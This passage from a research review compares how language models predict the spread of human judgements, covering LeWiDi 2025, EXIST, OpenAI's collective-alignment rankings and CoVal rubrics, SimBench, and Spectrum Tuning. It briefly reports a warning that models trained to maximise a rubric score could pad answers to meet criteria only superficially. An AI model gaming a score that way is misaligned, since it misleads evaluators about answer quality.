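| Neither, with a 27-billion-parameter model | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.120 | 0.246 |

Cutting the earlier labels to one made the results worse on every dataset in both tasks, and significantly so in seven of the eight comparisons. The error rose by about 80% on paraphrases but by less than 6% on irony. Removing demographics made a significant difference only on irony, where the effect was small.

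The paraphrase result is especially informative because the prompt for that dataset included the rater's code. The model was trained on hundreds of labels from each of the four raters, so it could in theory have learned to associate each code with that rater's habits. It evidently did this badly and needed the rater's labels in the prompt.

Training on the competition dataset helped on sarcasm and irony, which have tens of thousands of labels, but made no significant difference on the two small datasets. On sarcasm and irony, even the 27-billion-parameter model did worse without this training than the full 12-billion-parameter system.

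Sorensen and Choi compared many labels from the right rater with one label from that rater, but not with many labels from other people, so some of the benefit could come from seeing more examples of the task. In PluriHarms, which came closer to that comparison, a rater's own ratings helped GPT-4.1 much more than the crowd's averages did. Together, the two results are fairly strong evidence that a rater's history contains information about the rater, though much of that information could be about how the person uses the scale.

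DeMeVa reached second place with a simpler method, which Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*. They gave GPT-4o ten examples that a rater had already labelled, with no demographics and no further training. They chose the ten either for their similarity to the new item or to match the proportions in which the rater had used each answer. The difference was small, with a rater-level error on sarcasm of 0.175 for similar examples and 0.172 for matched proportions.

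The choice of model mattered more. On irony, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B had errors between 0.375 and 0.399, well above the 0.316 from always guessing the most frequent answer. Ignatev and colleagues blame the models' weak support for some of the nine languages.

The models reproduced some raters' individual habits. One of the four paraphrase raters often gave a 0 to unrelated questions where the others chose negative numbers. The models tended to do the same when predicting that rater's labels, and never predicted a 0 for two raters who seldom used it. They were worse at predicting which items raters would disagree on. When a post reminisced about old Indian coins and the reply was "How old are you?", most raters saw irony, though nothing in the wording suggests it. The models often predicted that everyone would agree on items like this. Ignatev and colleagues suggest that a model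 may be unable to represent every view completely, which seems too strong a conclusion from a few examples and three models.

### Teams that gained from demographics

Demographics did help in some cases. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, the McMaster team improved its RoBERTa model by adding demographic information, with the largest gains from nationality and ethnicity. The twinhter team also benefited from rater information, mostly on the datasets with few raters.

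The gains on small datasets are probably weak evidence about demographic groups. The paraphrase and inference datasets have four raters each, and the files list each rater's age, gender, nationality and education. One paraphrase rater is a 26-year-old Chinese man studying for a master's degree. With so few raters, such a description can identify one person. The model then learns how that person answers, and any other detail that distinguished the raters would give the same result.

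The McMaster result is harder to dismiss, because the irony dataset has 506 raters and records their ethnicity and nationality. But McMaster's rater-level error on irony was 0.311, not significantly better than the baseline's 0.316. Demographics may have improved McMaster's model without making it good at predicting individual raters' labels.

The type of system may also matter. A person's age adds less information for a model that is given 30 of that person's earlier answers than for a model given none. Results from two other teams that trained smaller models offer some support for this. LPI-RIT reported that adding a rater's code made its predictions more stable, and NLP-ResTeam found that a summary of how a rater tends to label often worked better than demographics, though the best choice depended on the metric. Neither team beat the most-frequent baseline overall, so their findings are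 weaker evidence.

Gaps in the data could have hidden some effect of demographics in the winning system. The sarcasm files record only age and gender, with some values missing, and the sample irony prompt in Sorensen and Choi's paper has a blank demographics line. Still, their result agrees with DICES, where demographic variables explained almost nothing beyond the differences between individual raters. The competition evidence suggests that asking a person for a few dozen judgements is more useful than asking for their demographic details, at least for predicting that person's judgements.

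### What the 2025 design could not test

Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the competition therefore did not measure how well systems handle new raters, which they expect to be critical in real use. Opt-ICL could adapt to a new rater who supplied some labels, since it takes them from the prompt, but nobody tested this. A system that had learned the habits of four raters would have no basis for predicting a new rater's labels. This is a reason to treat twinhter's wins on the small datasets as less important than Opt-ICL's on the large ones.

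The organisers also deliberately chose weak baselines because they did not want to discourage entrants as in 2021. On the paraphrase dataset, always predicting the most frequent answer gave an error of 0.362, about the same as random guessing (0.367). Predicting each rater's own most frequent answer would have been a more useful comparison. Without it, the results don't show whether a system learned that a rater tends to give high scores or how that rater reads a particular pair of questions.

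It's also uncertain how well the findings carry over to moral questions. People may apply moral standards more consistently than they detect irony, and then their earlier answers would be more informative. Or their standards may depend heavily on the topic, and then 30 verdicts on family quarrels would be of little use for predicting how they would judge a dispute at work. The 2023 datasets would have been better suited to testing this, but that edition had no rater-level task.

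### EXIST and the competitions since 2025

The series website, LeWiDi (2025), lists no edition after the third. This is weak evidence about the organisers' plans, because the site still listed the third edition as coming soon well after it had taken place. EXIST (sEXism Identification in Social neTworks), a separate series on sexism in social media, has continued to use soft labels. It began in 2021 and held its sixth edition in 2026.

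The 2026 edition of EXIST covered 8,294 memes and TikTok videos in English and Spanish. For each one, systems had to predict whether raters found it sexist, what its author intended, and which kinds of sexism it contained, such as stereotyping or objectification. The data include the raters' individual labels. The organisers also recorded eye movements, heart rate and brain activity while people viewed the items, hoping to capture reactions that the labels miss.

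Sexism is a more normative subject than irony, but annotators in EXIST can answer "yes" without condemning a meme, because the label also covers memes that describe or criticise sexism. A feminist joke about a sexist boss can count, for example. The question about intention distinguishes memes that are themselves sexist from those that pass judgement on sexism, so anyone studying disapproval needs both answers.

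EXIST scores systems against both a single label and the soft label, but has no rater-level task. A meme gets the single label "sexist" only if more than three raters chose it, which suggests six raters per meme. The organisers exclude memes on which neither answer reaches that threshold, whereas LeWiDi's organisers broke ties at random in 2023. Excluding them avoids meaningless labels, but it also removes the most divided memes from the single-label evaluation, so only the soft-label scores show how systems handle them.

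Participation has grown well beyond LeWiDi's. In 2026, 122 teams submitted 1,306 sets of predictions, including 523 with soft labels. The main score, ICM-Soft, measures how much information a prediction shares with the raters' labels and penalises some mistakes more than others. For example, confusing a sexist meme with a harmless one lowers the score more than confusing two kinds of sexism.

On the EXIST (2026) leaderboard, the best soft-label entry for judging whether a video is sexist had a normalised score of 0.594, where the raters' own labels score 1. The normalised score overstates the entry's performance, because the published figures fit a formula that turns a raw score of 0 into 0.5. The entry's raw score was 0.54 out of a possible 2.85, or 19%. Its cross-entropy was 1.23, worse than the 0.78 to 0.84 of the next three entries, so which entry wins still depends on the metric.

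## OpenAI's public rankings of how an assistant should answer

DICES and PluriHarms record whether people find a reply or a request harmful, but not what they would want a chatbot to answer instead. OpenAI put that question to about 1,000 people in 19 countries and published the results as two datasets. The first, Collective Alignment 1, accompanied OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) and contains the raters' rankings of possible answers, their reasons and their demographic details. The second, released in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), contains the criteria for a good answer that the same raters wrote or scored. OpenAI also used the study to revise its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave.

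### What the raters saw

OpenAI generated the prompts artificially from realistic scenarios. They cover 12 principles on which reasonable people might differ, such as fairness, empathy and the treatment of political views, all from the February 2025 Model Spec. One prompt asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. In another, a manager wants to avoid hiring women without being sued. A third, which Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* reproduces, asks for an explicit novella about honeymooners in Santorini.

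Each prompt came with four candidate answers, also written by language models. According to the 2025 account, three represented different realistic opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Hitzig and colleagues instead say that a model simulated various viewpoints and that four answers were then chosen at random. Only the first procedure guarantees that the four included an ordinary chatbot reply. Under either procedure, raters had to rank the four answers even if they disliked them all, so a first-place ranking doesn't show that the rater found the answer acceptable.

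Raters reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts each. For every prompt, they ranked the answers, explained the ranking, and scored six ready-made criteria from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to +10 (the answer should do this). They could also write and score their own criteria. They had to read English but could give their reasons in their native language.

About 17 people rated each prompt, so the average sampling error on an evenly divided question is about 10 percentage points. About a third of the raters lived in the United States, which leaves an average of fewer than one rater per prompt from each of the other 18 countries. The data therefore can't show how Kenyans and Chileans differ on a particular prompt, though a comparison across many prompts might reveal broad differences.

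### Comparing the rankings with the Model Spec

The raters never read the Model Spec. To compare their preferences with it, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that received the Spec and ranked the same four answers. People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time when it used GPT-5 Thinking. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

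The 80% measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that another model might interpret it differently. The model that produced the rankings was also trained on human preference data, which probably influenced them. Some of its agreement with the raters may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec, in which case the 80% overstates how well the written rules match public opinion.

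Models can also misapply the rules. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models, found that GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's specification 79% of the time on average and did worse on avoiding political manipulation. GPT-4.1 is a different model from the ranker and was doing a different task, but politics is one of the areas where the raters and the ranker disagreed. Some of that disagreement could come from the ranker's mistakes.

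### Which changes OpenAI adopted

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and reasons, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the raters'. In the other method, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether the raters' reasons supported them. The researcher inferred that raters wanted the assistant to respond to indirect hints of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. The raters never saw the final proposals, so they could not correct a misreading.

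OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) summarises the main decisions:

- **Adopted:** clearer wording on political content. The old text allowed general persuasive political content. The new text allows content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic, politician or party, provided it does not exploit the characteristics of a person or group.
- **Not adopted:** more freedom to tailor political content to particular people. Many raters favoured this, but OpenAI cited the risk of large-scale individual targeting.
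- **Deferred:** erotica for consenting adults. A large share of raters supported it, and OpenAI already intended to move in that direction, but it wanted more research and product work first.

The new political wording appears in the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). That version still bars models from writing erotica by default, but the company was "exploring" how to allow it in age-appropriate settings. Two other passages match themes from the study and may have come from it. One tells models to treat indirect suicidal statements as seriously as explicit ones when the context suggests a real risk, and the other gives criticism of conversion therapy as an example of an acceptable answer.

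OpenAI had warned that public input was less likely to change rules near the top of its hierarchy of instructions. Both proposals it held back concern rules that users cannot override. The wording it adopted also concerns such a rule, but it clarifies the rule and keeps the ban on targeted persuasion.

OpenAI is cautious about the rankings because raters judged one conversation at a time. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a single tailored letter may not have considered how millions of them could affect an election. This is a fair objection to treating the rankings as a vote, but it also gives the company a lot of room to decide which preferences count. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes and that staff from several departments approve them. The public supplies evidence for these decisions but has no vote on them.

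### The full and core sets of criteria

A ranking shows which answer a rater preferred, but not why. The rater may have liked its tone, its length or the view it expressed. CoVal is designed to record these reasons in a form that researchers can check against any new answer. Its name stands for "crowd-originated, values-aware rubrics", where a rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer.

Hitzig and colleagues first used language models to remove comments such as "I like this" and criteria that were unclear, irrelevant, too subjective or self-contradictory, such as a requirement to be neutral and take a side. The remaining 986 prompts and about 15,000 rater-written criteria make up CoVal-full. The filter may have removed some reasonable views that raters had expressed badly, and deciding what is "too subjective" is itself a value judgement.

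CoVal-core is a much shorter version. A language model, with human review, rewrote every criterion as something an answer should do, merged those that repeated each other, and selected up to four non-conflicting criteria per prompt with the highest average ratings. About 95% of the prompts have four core criteria, and the rest have two or three.

For example, the prompt about universal basic income has 13 criteria in the full set and four in the core set. The two sets are matched here by content.

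| Full set | Core set |
|---|---|
| Four criteria ask for data, studies or examples of places that have tried it | Cite evidence from real trials and studies |
| Two ask for both the advantages and the disadvantages | Give both sides so that users can reach their own conclusion |
| One, with a negative rating, is that the answer hints that poorer people are lazy | Do not imply that poorer people are lazy |
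| Two concern incentives to work, including a payment that covers only basic needs | Discuss incentives to work, including a payment at subsistence level |
| Take a clear, one-sided position (negative rating) | – |
| Stay neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming | – |
| Explain where the idea came from | – |
| Leave out moral and policy outcomes unrelated to the economy | – |

The core set loses little by merging four requests for evidence. Leaving out the one-sided position fits its negative average rating, but the core set can't show whether some raters wanted one. The core set also leaves the conclusion to the user, although raters gave a positive average rating to two criteria that differ from this. One, about advantages and disadvantages, required the answer to reach a conclusion, and the other allowed it to take a side if the evidence was overwhelming. Anyone who saw only the core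 set would think the raters wanted a chatbot to stay neutral on this question whatever the evidence.

On another prompt, about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should avoid religious commentary, and another was that it should include the Islamic context. Both had positive averages, but neither was kept in the core set.

The selected criteria can also conflict. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under the core criteria, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional religious beliefs would probably regard that affirmation as an opinion.

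### Turning criteria into a score

In the full set, each criterion that an answer meets contributes

m × n^(1/4)

where m is the criterion's average rating and n is the number of people who rated it. The contributions are added up and divided by the highest achievable total. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria with more raters, but only slightly. A criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with a single rater and the same average.

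Suppose 16 raters give "present both sides" an average of +6 and "hint that poorer people are lazy" an average of −5. One rater also writes "take a clear position" and scores it +9. The contributions are 12, −10 and 9, so the item from one rater has three quarters of the weight of "present both sides", which all 16 rated. The highest possible total is 21. A balanced answer that avoids the insult scores 12/21, or 0.57, and a one-sided answer that avoids it scores 9/21, or 0.43.

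This happens often because raters never saw each other's criteria, so each written-in criterion was rated only by the person who wrote it. If everyone saw the same six ready-made criteria for a prompt, about nine of the average 15 each had a rating from only one person. People are also likely to write down things they care about and score them highly.

Averaging hides disagreement on the other criteria. If half the raters give a criterion +10 and half give it −10, it contributes nothing to the score, just like a criterion that nobody cares about.

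The core score is the share of core criteria that an answer meets, with each criterion weighted equally. Hitzig and colleagues present both scores as experimental and warn that a higher score is not always better.

### Whether the criteria predict new rankings

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 raters for a second study of 140 of the prompts. Of the raters, 685 had taken part in the first study and 297 were new, from 31 countries. Each rater ranked three answers to each of up to 20 prompts: the answer the first group had liked best, a rewrite with up to three of the criteria added, and a rewrite that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

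When two answers had different scores, raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The result was similar for the full and core sets and for returning and new raters. The scores better predicted the crowd's overall order, which is the average of all the rankings of a prompt. The full set put 75% of the pairs in the same order as the crowd, and the core set 76%.

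The two results are consistent if raters often disagreed. Suppose they split 72 to 28 on every pair of answers. A score that picks the crowd's favourite 75% of the time would then match 61% of individual choices (0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.28). Always picking the favourite would match only 72%, and two randomly chosen raters would agree with each other 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²). Hitzig and colleagues plot the actual agreement between raters. If it is near this rough estimate of 60%, the score predicts a rater's choice about as well as another rater's choice would.

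The full and core scores ordered about 90% of pairs the same way, so the reduction did little to weaken predictions of the crowd's preferences. But this test measures agreement with the prevailing taste, so a core set that had dropped every minority view could still do well on it.

The scores matched the crowd less well on the original answers, where the full set put 61% of pairs in the right order and the core set 58%. This is surprising because those answers had a wider range of scores, and preferences were usually easier to predict when two scores were further apart. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies directly. The first study's crowd order may have been noisier, since it rested on about 17 rankings per prompt, while the new raters alone could have supplied about 40 in the second. The match may also have been better in the second study because people generally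 preferred both rewrites to the original answer, and the rewrites also met more criteria. The reported figures combine all three pairings, so they don't show how much of the success came from the criteria themselves.

The Model Spec Ranker's 80% agreement was also measured on the original answers. OpenAI does not define that figure precisely enough for a firm comparison. If the two measures are similar, a model given the company's rules predicted the raters' rankings better than a score built from the raters' own criteria. The ranker's judgements could reflect anything in an answer, including its general quality, while the CoVal score counts only the listed criteria.

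### Differences among GPT-5 models

Hitzig and colleagues then scored five OpenAI models: the chat and thinking versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and an internal "helpful-only" version of GPT-5 that complies with harmful requests more often. All five scored well above 50% on both sets. The thinking models scored higher than the chat models, and the helpful-only model scored lowest.

The score is a sum over criteria, so a reader can see which criteria account for a difference between two models' scores. On the prompt about a family's beliefs on being gay, GPT-5 Thinking met all four core criteria and GPT-5 Chat met two. GPT-5 Chat did not encourage the parent to express unconditional love, and it did not supply three conversation starters and a short script. Someone who thinks a chatbot should not urge a parent to express unconditional love can drop that criterion and recalculate the scores.

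The same example raises doubts about the marking. Both models got credit for affirming that same-sex relationships are morally equal to heterosexual ones, but neither answer clearly meets that criterion as written. GPT-5 Chat's answer urged respect for everyone but left a blank for the family's own belief, and never affirmed that the relationships are morally equal. GPT-5 Thinking offered two scripts, one affirming and one based on a traditional religious view.

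Length may also explain part of the thinking model's advantage. Its answer was much longer, with separate advice for three age groups, which gave it more chances to meet the items on a checklist. Hitzig and colleagues warn that training models to maximise the score could produce wordy answers that meet the criteria only superficially.

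## How closely models reproduce human disagreement across the datasets

The results so far come from different measures, prompts and generations of models, so an average gap of 0.25 on Reddit verdicts is hard to compare with an alignment of 0.71 on opinion polls. SimBench, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, scores models on 20 datasets using one scale. It includes the Moral Machine, OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and DICES-990, but not the Reddit verdicts, PluriHarms, the LeWiDi data or OpenAI's rankings. Many of its other datasets cover subjects that have little to do with norms, such as jokes, lotteries and general knowledge. The best of 45 models had about 40% less error than a uniform guess. Post-training improved predictions where people agree but made them worse where people are split.

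### A score relative to guessing

For each item, Hu and colleagues tell the model who answered, for example users of the Moral Machine website, and compare its prediction with the actual answers. The basic score is

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

where P is the human distribution, Q is the model's prediction and U is a uniform guess. Suppose 80% of raters blame the man who looked through his partner's messages. A uniform guess misses by 0.30. A model that predicts 70% misses by 0.10, so it removes two thirds of the error and scores 67.

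This formula divides by zero when people split evenly, because the uniform guess then has no error. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the uniform guess's average error over the whole dataset. If a dataset had only two items, on which raters split 80/20 and 60/40, that average would be 0.20. The table shows how three models would score if each made the same prediction for both items.

| Prediction | Score on the 80/20 item | Score on the 60/40 item | Average |
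|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | −50 | 50 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 50 | −50 | 0 |
| 70/30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The 50/50 and 90/10 predictions tie at zero, but they do well on opposite kinds of item. A model that always predicts an even split will score well on divided items, and a model that is always confident in the majority answer will score well on near-unanimous ones, even if neither can tell the two kinds apart.

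### Model size, reasoning and type of question

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored highest, at 40.8. Its average total variation distance was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a uniform guess. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5. Of the 45 models, 34 scored below 20, including ten below zero.

Larger post-trained models generally did better. Llama 3.1's score rose from −0.2 at 8 billion parameters to 16.6 at 70 billion and 28.4 at 405 billion, or about 17 points for each tenfold increase in size. But Gemma 3 scored about the same at 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the base version of Llama 3.1 fell from 4.1 at 8 billion to 1.2 at 70 billion.

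Longer reasoning made little difference. It lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 40.8 to 39.5 and raised OpenAI o4-mini's from 27.8 to 29.0. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score from 34.6 to 33.1. Takemoto had found that reasoning brought models' Moral Machine choices closer to people's, but mainly in small models, so the two results are compatible.

The overall score mixes very different tasks. These are the scores on the datasets closest to normative judgement:

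| Dataset | Test items | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 500 | 78.0 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Three classic trolley problems | 15 | 70.7 | 59.1 | 44.0 |
| OpinionQA | 500 | 67.2 | 64.3 | 60.9 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 500 | 44.1 | 39.0 | 36.4 |
| Moral Machine | 500 | −38.2 | −47.7 | −28.2 |

The high DICES scores are probably less impressive than they look. Most of the DICES questions in SimBench ask about one kind of harm or bias, and most raters probably answered "no" to most of them. If 90% of raters say "no", 7% "yes" and 3% "unsure", a uniform guess over the three answers would miss by 0.57. A model that predicts 80%, 15% and 5% for every conversation, without reading any, would miss by 0.10 and score 82.

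On the Moral Machine, the five best models all did worse than a 50/50 guess. Hu and colleagues see this as part of a general gap between predicting people's stated opinions, which models do fairly well, and predicting their choices. The trolley problems don't fit that explanation, since they also involve a choice and Claude scored 70.7 on them. But there are only three trolley scenarios, and people have written about them so much that a model could have learned how people usually split on them.

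Another likely reason is that a 50/50 guess is hard to beat on the Moral Machine. Even the strong preference for the young corresponds to a split of only about 75 to 25, and several other preferences are much weaker. If the 50/50 guess is off by 20 percentage points on average, Claude's score means Claude is off by about 28. Takemoto's better results for large models don't contradict this, because they concern the strengths of overall preferences, not the split on each dilemma.

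SimBench also tests whether models can predict the answers of particular groups. On questions that divide groups the most, the five best models' scores fell by 1.3 to 4.6 points when the prompt named a group instead of the whole population. The drop was largest for groups defined by religiosity (9.9 points) and small for men and women (1.2). Models therefore seem to struggle most with groups whose moral views are likely to be distinctive.

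### Post-training helps where people agree

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. They sorted the questions by normalised entropy, the entropy of people's answers divided by its maximum. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly among all the answers. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions with low entropy. This gain shrank steadily as entropy rose, and above around 0.8 post-training lowered the score.

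For a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, so post-training can make predictions worse even when there is a clear majority.

Across the averages of 25 groups of questions, the correlation between entropy and the benefit of post-training was −0.94. Individual questions varied much more. A regression on single predictions, which also accounted for the model and the dataset, explained only 17% of the variation in error.

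Arithmetic also explains some of the pattern. A model that switched from always predicting 50/50 to always predicting 90/10 would gain 100 points on the 80/20 item in the example above and lose 100 on the 60/40 item, without learning anything about either. So the finding shows that post-trained models make more one-sided predictions, but not that they are worse at identifying which questions divide people.

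Hu and colleagues attribute the one-sidedness to the objectives used at each stage of training. Pre-training minimises KL(P‖Q), which heavily penalises a model Q for giving little probability to something common in the data P. Learning from human feedback is closer to minimising the reverse, KL(Q‖P), where P is now a target distribution that favours highly rated answers. This mainly penalises the model for giving answers that are unlikely under the target, so the model can leave out some of the good ones. If the target is 60/40 and the model gives 99/1, KL(P‖Q) is 1.18 and KL(Q‖P) is only 0.46 (in natural logarithms).

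The theory is about a model's own answers. SimBench measures the percentages that post-trained models give when asked about other people, so the theory can explain its results only indirectly.

### Separating better predictions from reduced spread

Post-training reduces spread, yet the best models on SimBench are all post-trained. Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to explain this. It splits the effect of post-training into a part that works through the spread of the model's predictions and a part that doesn't. It has two regressions, simplified here:

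spread = a × post-trained + controls

score = c × post-trained + b × spread + controls

"Post-trained" is 1 for a post-trained model and 0 for a base model, and "spread" is the normalised entropy of the model's prediction. The controls are the entropy of people's answers, the model family and the dataset.

Post-training reduced spread by 0.11 (a), and each additional unit of spread raised the score by 15.60 points (b). Multiplying the unrounded values of a and b gives the indirect effect, a loss of 1.74 points. The direct effect (c) was a gain of 6.46 points, so the total effect was a gain of 4.72 points.

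Hu and colleagues suggest that the direct effect comes from following instructions better and from better reasoning about the group in the prompt. They didn't measure either, so the 6.46 points are what remains after accounting for spread. The analysis also assumes that more spread is equally useful on every question, although their results suggest it helps on divided questions and hurts on the others. The loss of 1.74 is therefore an average over both kinds of question and probably understates the harm on the most divided ones.

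More seriously, SimBench uses token probabilities for base models but percentages in the written output for post-trained ones. The effect it attributes to post-training therefore includes the effect of changing the method.

### The method can reverse the ranking

Hu and colleagues had good reason to use different methods, because when they tried both on post-trained models, stated percentages did much better every time than token probabilities, which often scored far below zero. This agrees with Meister and colleagues' GPT-4 results.

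*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found the same with newer models. On questions from the General Social Survey, predictions differed from the human distribution by 0.011 to 0.023 when the models stated a distribution, and by 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. On the World Values Survey, the differences were about 0.04 for stated distributions and 0.23 to 0.38 for single answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) deals with the problem in SimBench's comparison by asking base models to state distributions too. It averages several replies from the base models because their replies are more erratic, and it describes the two kinds of model as having different strengths.

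Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to estimate how various American groups had answered opinion polls and rated books. The workers' average distance from the real answers was 0.250, slightly worse than the 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. The researchers don't find this reassuring, because people are known to misjudge their political opponents and guesses from strangers wouldn't be accepted in place of a survey.

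They also found that models relied on stereotypes when the prompt gave only the name of a group. When models answered as Democrats, 13% of their answers about reading a given book were "very unlikely", compared with 33% of real Democrats' answers. Showing the models how the group had answered five similar questions greatly reduced the error. A name alone seems to give a model too little information about a group, even when the model is good at stating distributions.

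### Training that restores the spread

Developers could also train models to reproduce variation. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, such as one person's survey responses or random draws from a distribution. Each training text describes a task and then lists inputs and answers in random order. The model learns only from predicting the answers. It predicts the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers. With each further answer, it can narrow its predictions to fit the source. The winning system in LeWiDi 2025 had a very similar first stage of training.

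The researchers trained three base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on seven datasets from other sources. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is better) over all seven and the results for GlobalOpinionQA.

| Version | Average, all models and datasets | GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma 3 12B | GlobalOpinionQA, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.083 | 0.094 | 0.108 |
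| Ordinary post-training | 0.228 | 0.270 | 0.163 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 | 0.077 | 0.091 |

Spectrum Tuning significantly improved on the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons and did worse in one. Most of its advantage over ordinary post-training therefore comes from keeping what the base model already had. It also makes the base model easier to use, raising the share of probability on permitted answers from about half to more than 90%. However, the resulting models generally do worse than ordinary post-trained ones on tests of general ability, so they wouldn't make good replacements for a chatbot.

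These results seem to contradict SimBench, where the post-trained version of Gemma 3 12B scored 18.6 and the base version 7.7. Here, the post-trained version is nearly three times as far from people's answers as the base version. The datasets differ, but the main reason is probably that Sorensen and colleagues used token probabilities for every version. Token probabilities allow a fair comparison of how the models themselves would answer, but not of what they can report about people.

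Ordinary post-training also affected how well models predicted individuals' answers. Sorensen and colleagues gave models examples from one source, often a single person, and had them predict that source's next answer. Post-training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in only 7. The same models used examples as well as before on ordinary tests of ability, so the problem seems specific to tasks in which the examples have to override what the model would otherwise predict.

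### The same verdict for different reasons

All of these scores compare answers but not the reasons for them. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared both in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. They chose 500 short items from ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and had three raters label each one. For 300 items, raters and models also chose reasons, such as harm, disrespect or a broken promise, from a fixed list.

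Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88% to 89% of the items. The researchers chose clear items, and the raters agreed with one another 88% of the time, so this result is consistent with what SimBench found on divided questions.

Models and raters differed more in the reasons they gave. In one item, someone is asked whether they are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and says no, because they stole the car. All the raters and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three raters called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across the 100 items about duties and excuses, raters likewise chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38%, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models also mentioned broken promises much less often than the raters did.

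A model that rejects the excuse because stealing is wrong might wrongly accept an equally irrelevant excuse that involves no wrongdoing. A score based only on labels can't reveal this risk unless the test includes such an item. The model's stated reasons don't prove this risk either, since they may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The raters also disagreed with one another about reasons, almost as much as they disagreed with the models, which weakens the contrast. For the moral principles behind the duty items, the average overlap in choices was 0.27 between two raters and 0.24 between a rater and a model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The leading models overlapped far more with each other, at 0.48. This result and the Moral Dilemma Dataset, where models drew on a narrower range of values than people did, both suggest that the models lack variety as much as they favour the wrong reasons.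 The human figures are rough because there were only five raters, all from a broadly Central European background.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have published SimBench scores for the leading models of late 2026. Among eight of the older models, SimBench scores correlated strongly (0.94) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable models may therefore be better at estimating how people's answers divide, but eight models are too few for a forecast.

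Newer models still produce too little variety when they simulate individual people. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) had GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each simulate 4,277 participants in 15 social science studies. All three reproduced the distribution of responses less well than a smaller Qwen model and exaggerated the effects of the experiments. Researchers usually divide an effect by the standard deviation of the responses, so if simulated people answer too similarly, even a modest difference looks large. In one study, each of the three models gave identical responses throughout a pair of conditions.

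The same paper introduces Chiron, a model adapted to predict human behaviour. Its average distribution error was 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the other four models. Additional training had a similar effect in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), where the average variance of the simulated answers to 22 survey questions rose from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the 0.10 among real respondents. But the distributions still differed significantly from the real ones on at least 21 of the 22 questions, so a model can produce about the right amount of disagreement and still get the distribution of answers wrong. Neither study focuses on moral questions.

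### How far the cases agree

For a rough comparison, the table converts results from several studies into the proportion by which the model's error was smaller than that of a uniform guess. SimBench's figures are its published scores.

| Test | Model and method | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, in SimBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stated percentages | 67% |
| GlobalOpinionQA, in SimBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stated percentages | 44% |
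| Moral Machine, in SimBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stated percentages | −38% |
| Polls and book ratings, Meister and colleagues | GPT-4, stated percentages | 37% |
| Polls and book ratings, Meister and colleagues | GPT-4, token probabilities | −52% |
| OpinionQA, Suh and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 22% |
| OpinionQA, Suh and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, trained on other polls | 47% |
| Moral Dilemma Dataset, Russo and colleagues | best single models, repeated verdicts | about 0% |
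| Moral Dilemma Dataset, Russo and colleagues | panel of models with value profiles | about 70% |

Suh and colleagues used Wasserstein distance and the others used total variation distance, but the choice of metric probably matters much less than how a model's answers are obtained. Changing the method changed GPT-4's score by 89 points on the same questions, while the best and worst of the 45 models on SimBench are 62 points apart. A low score from token probabilities or repeated verdicts is therefore weak evidence that a model can't estimate how people divide, and a high score from stated percentages is weak evidence that its own answers will vary as people's do.

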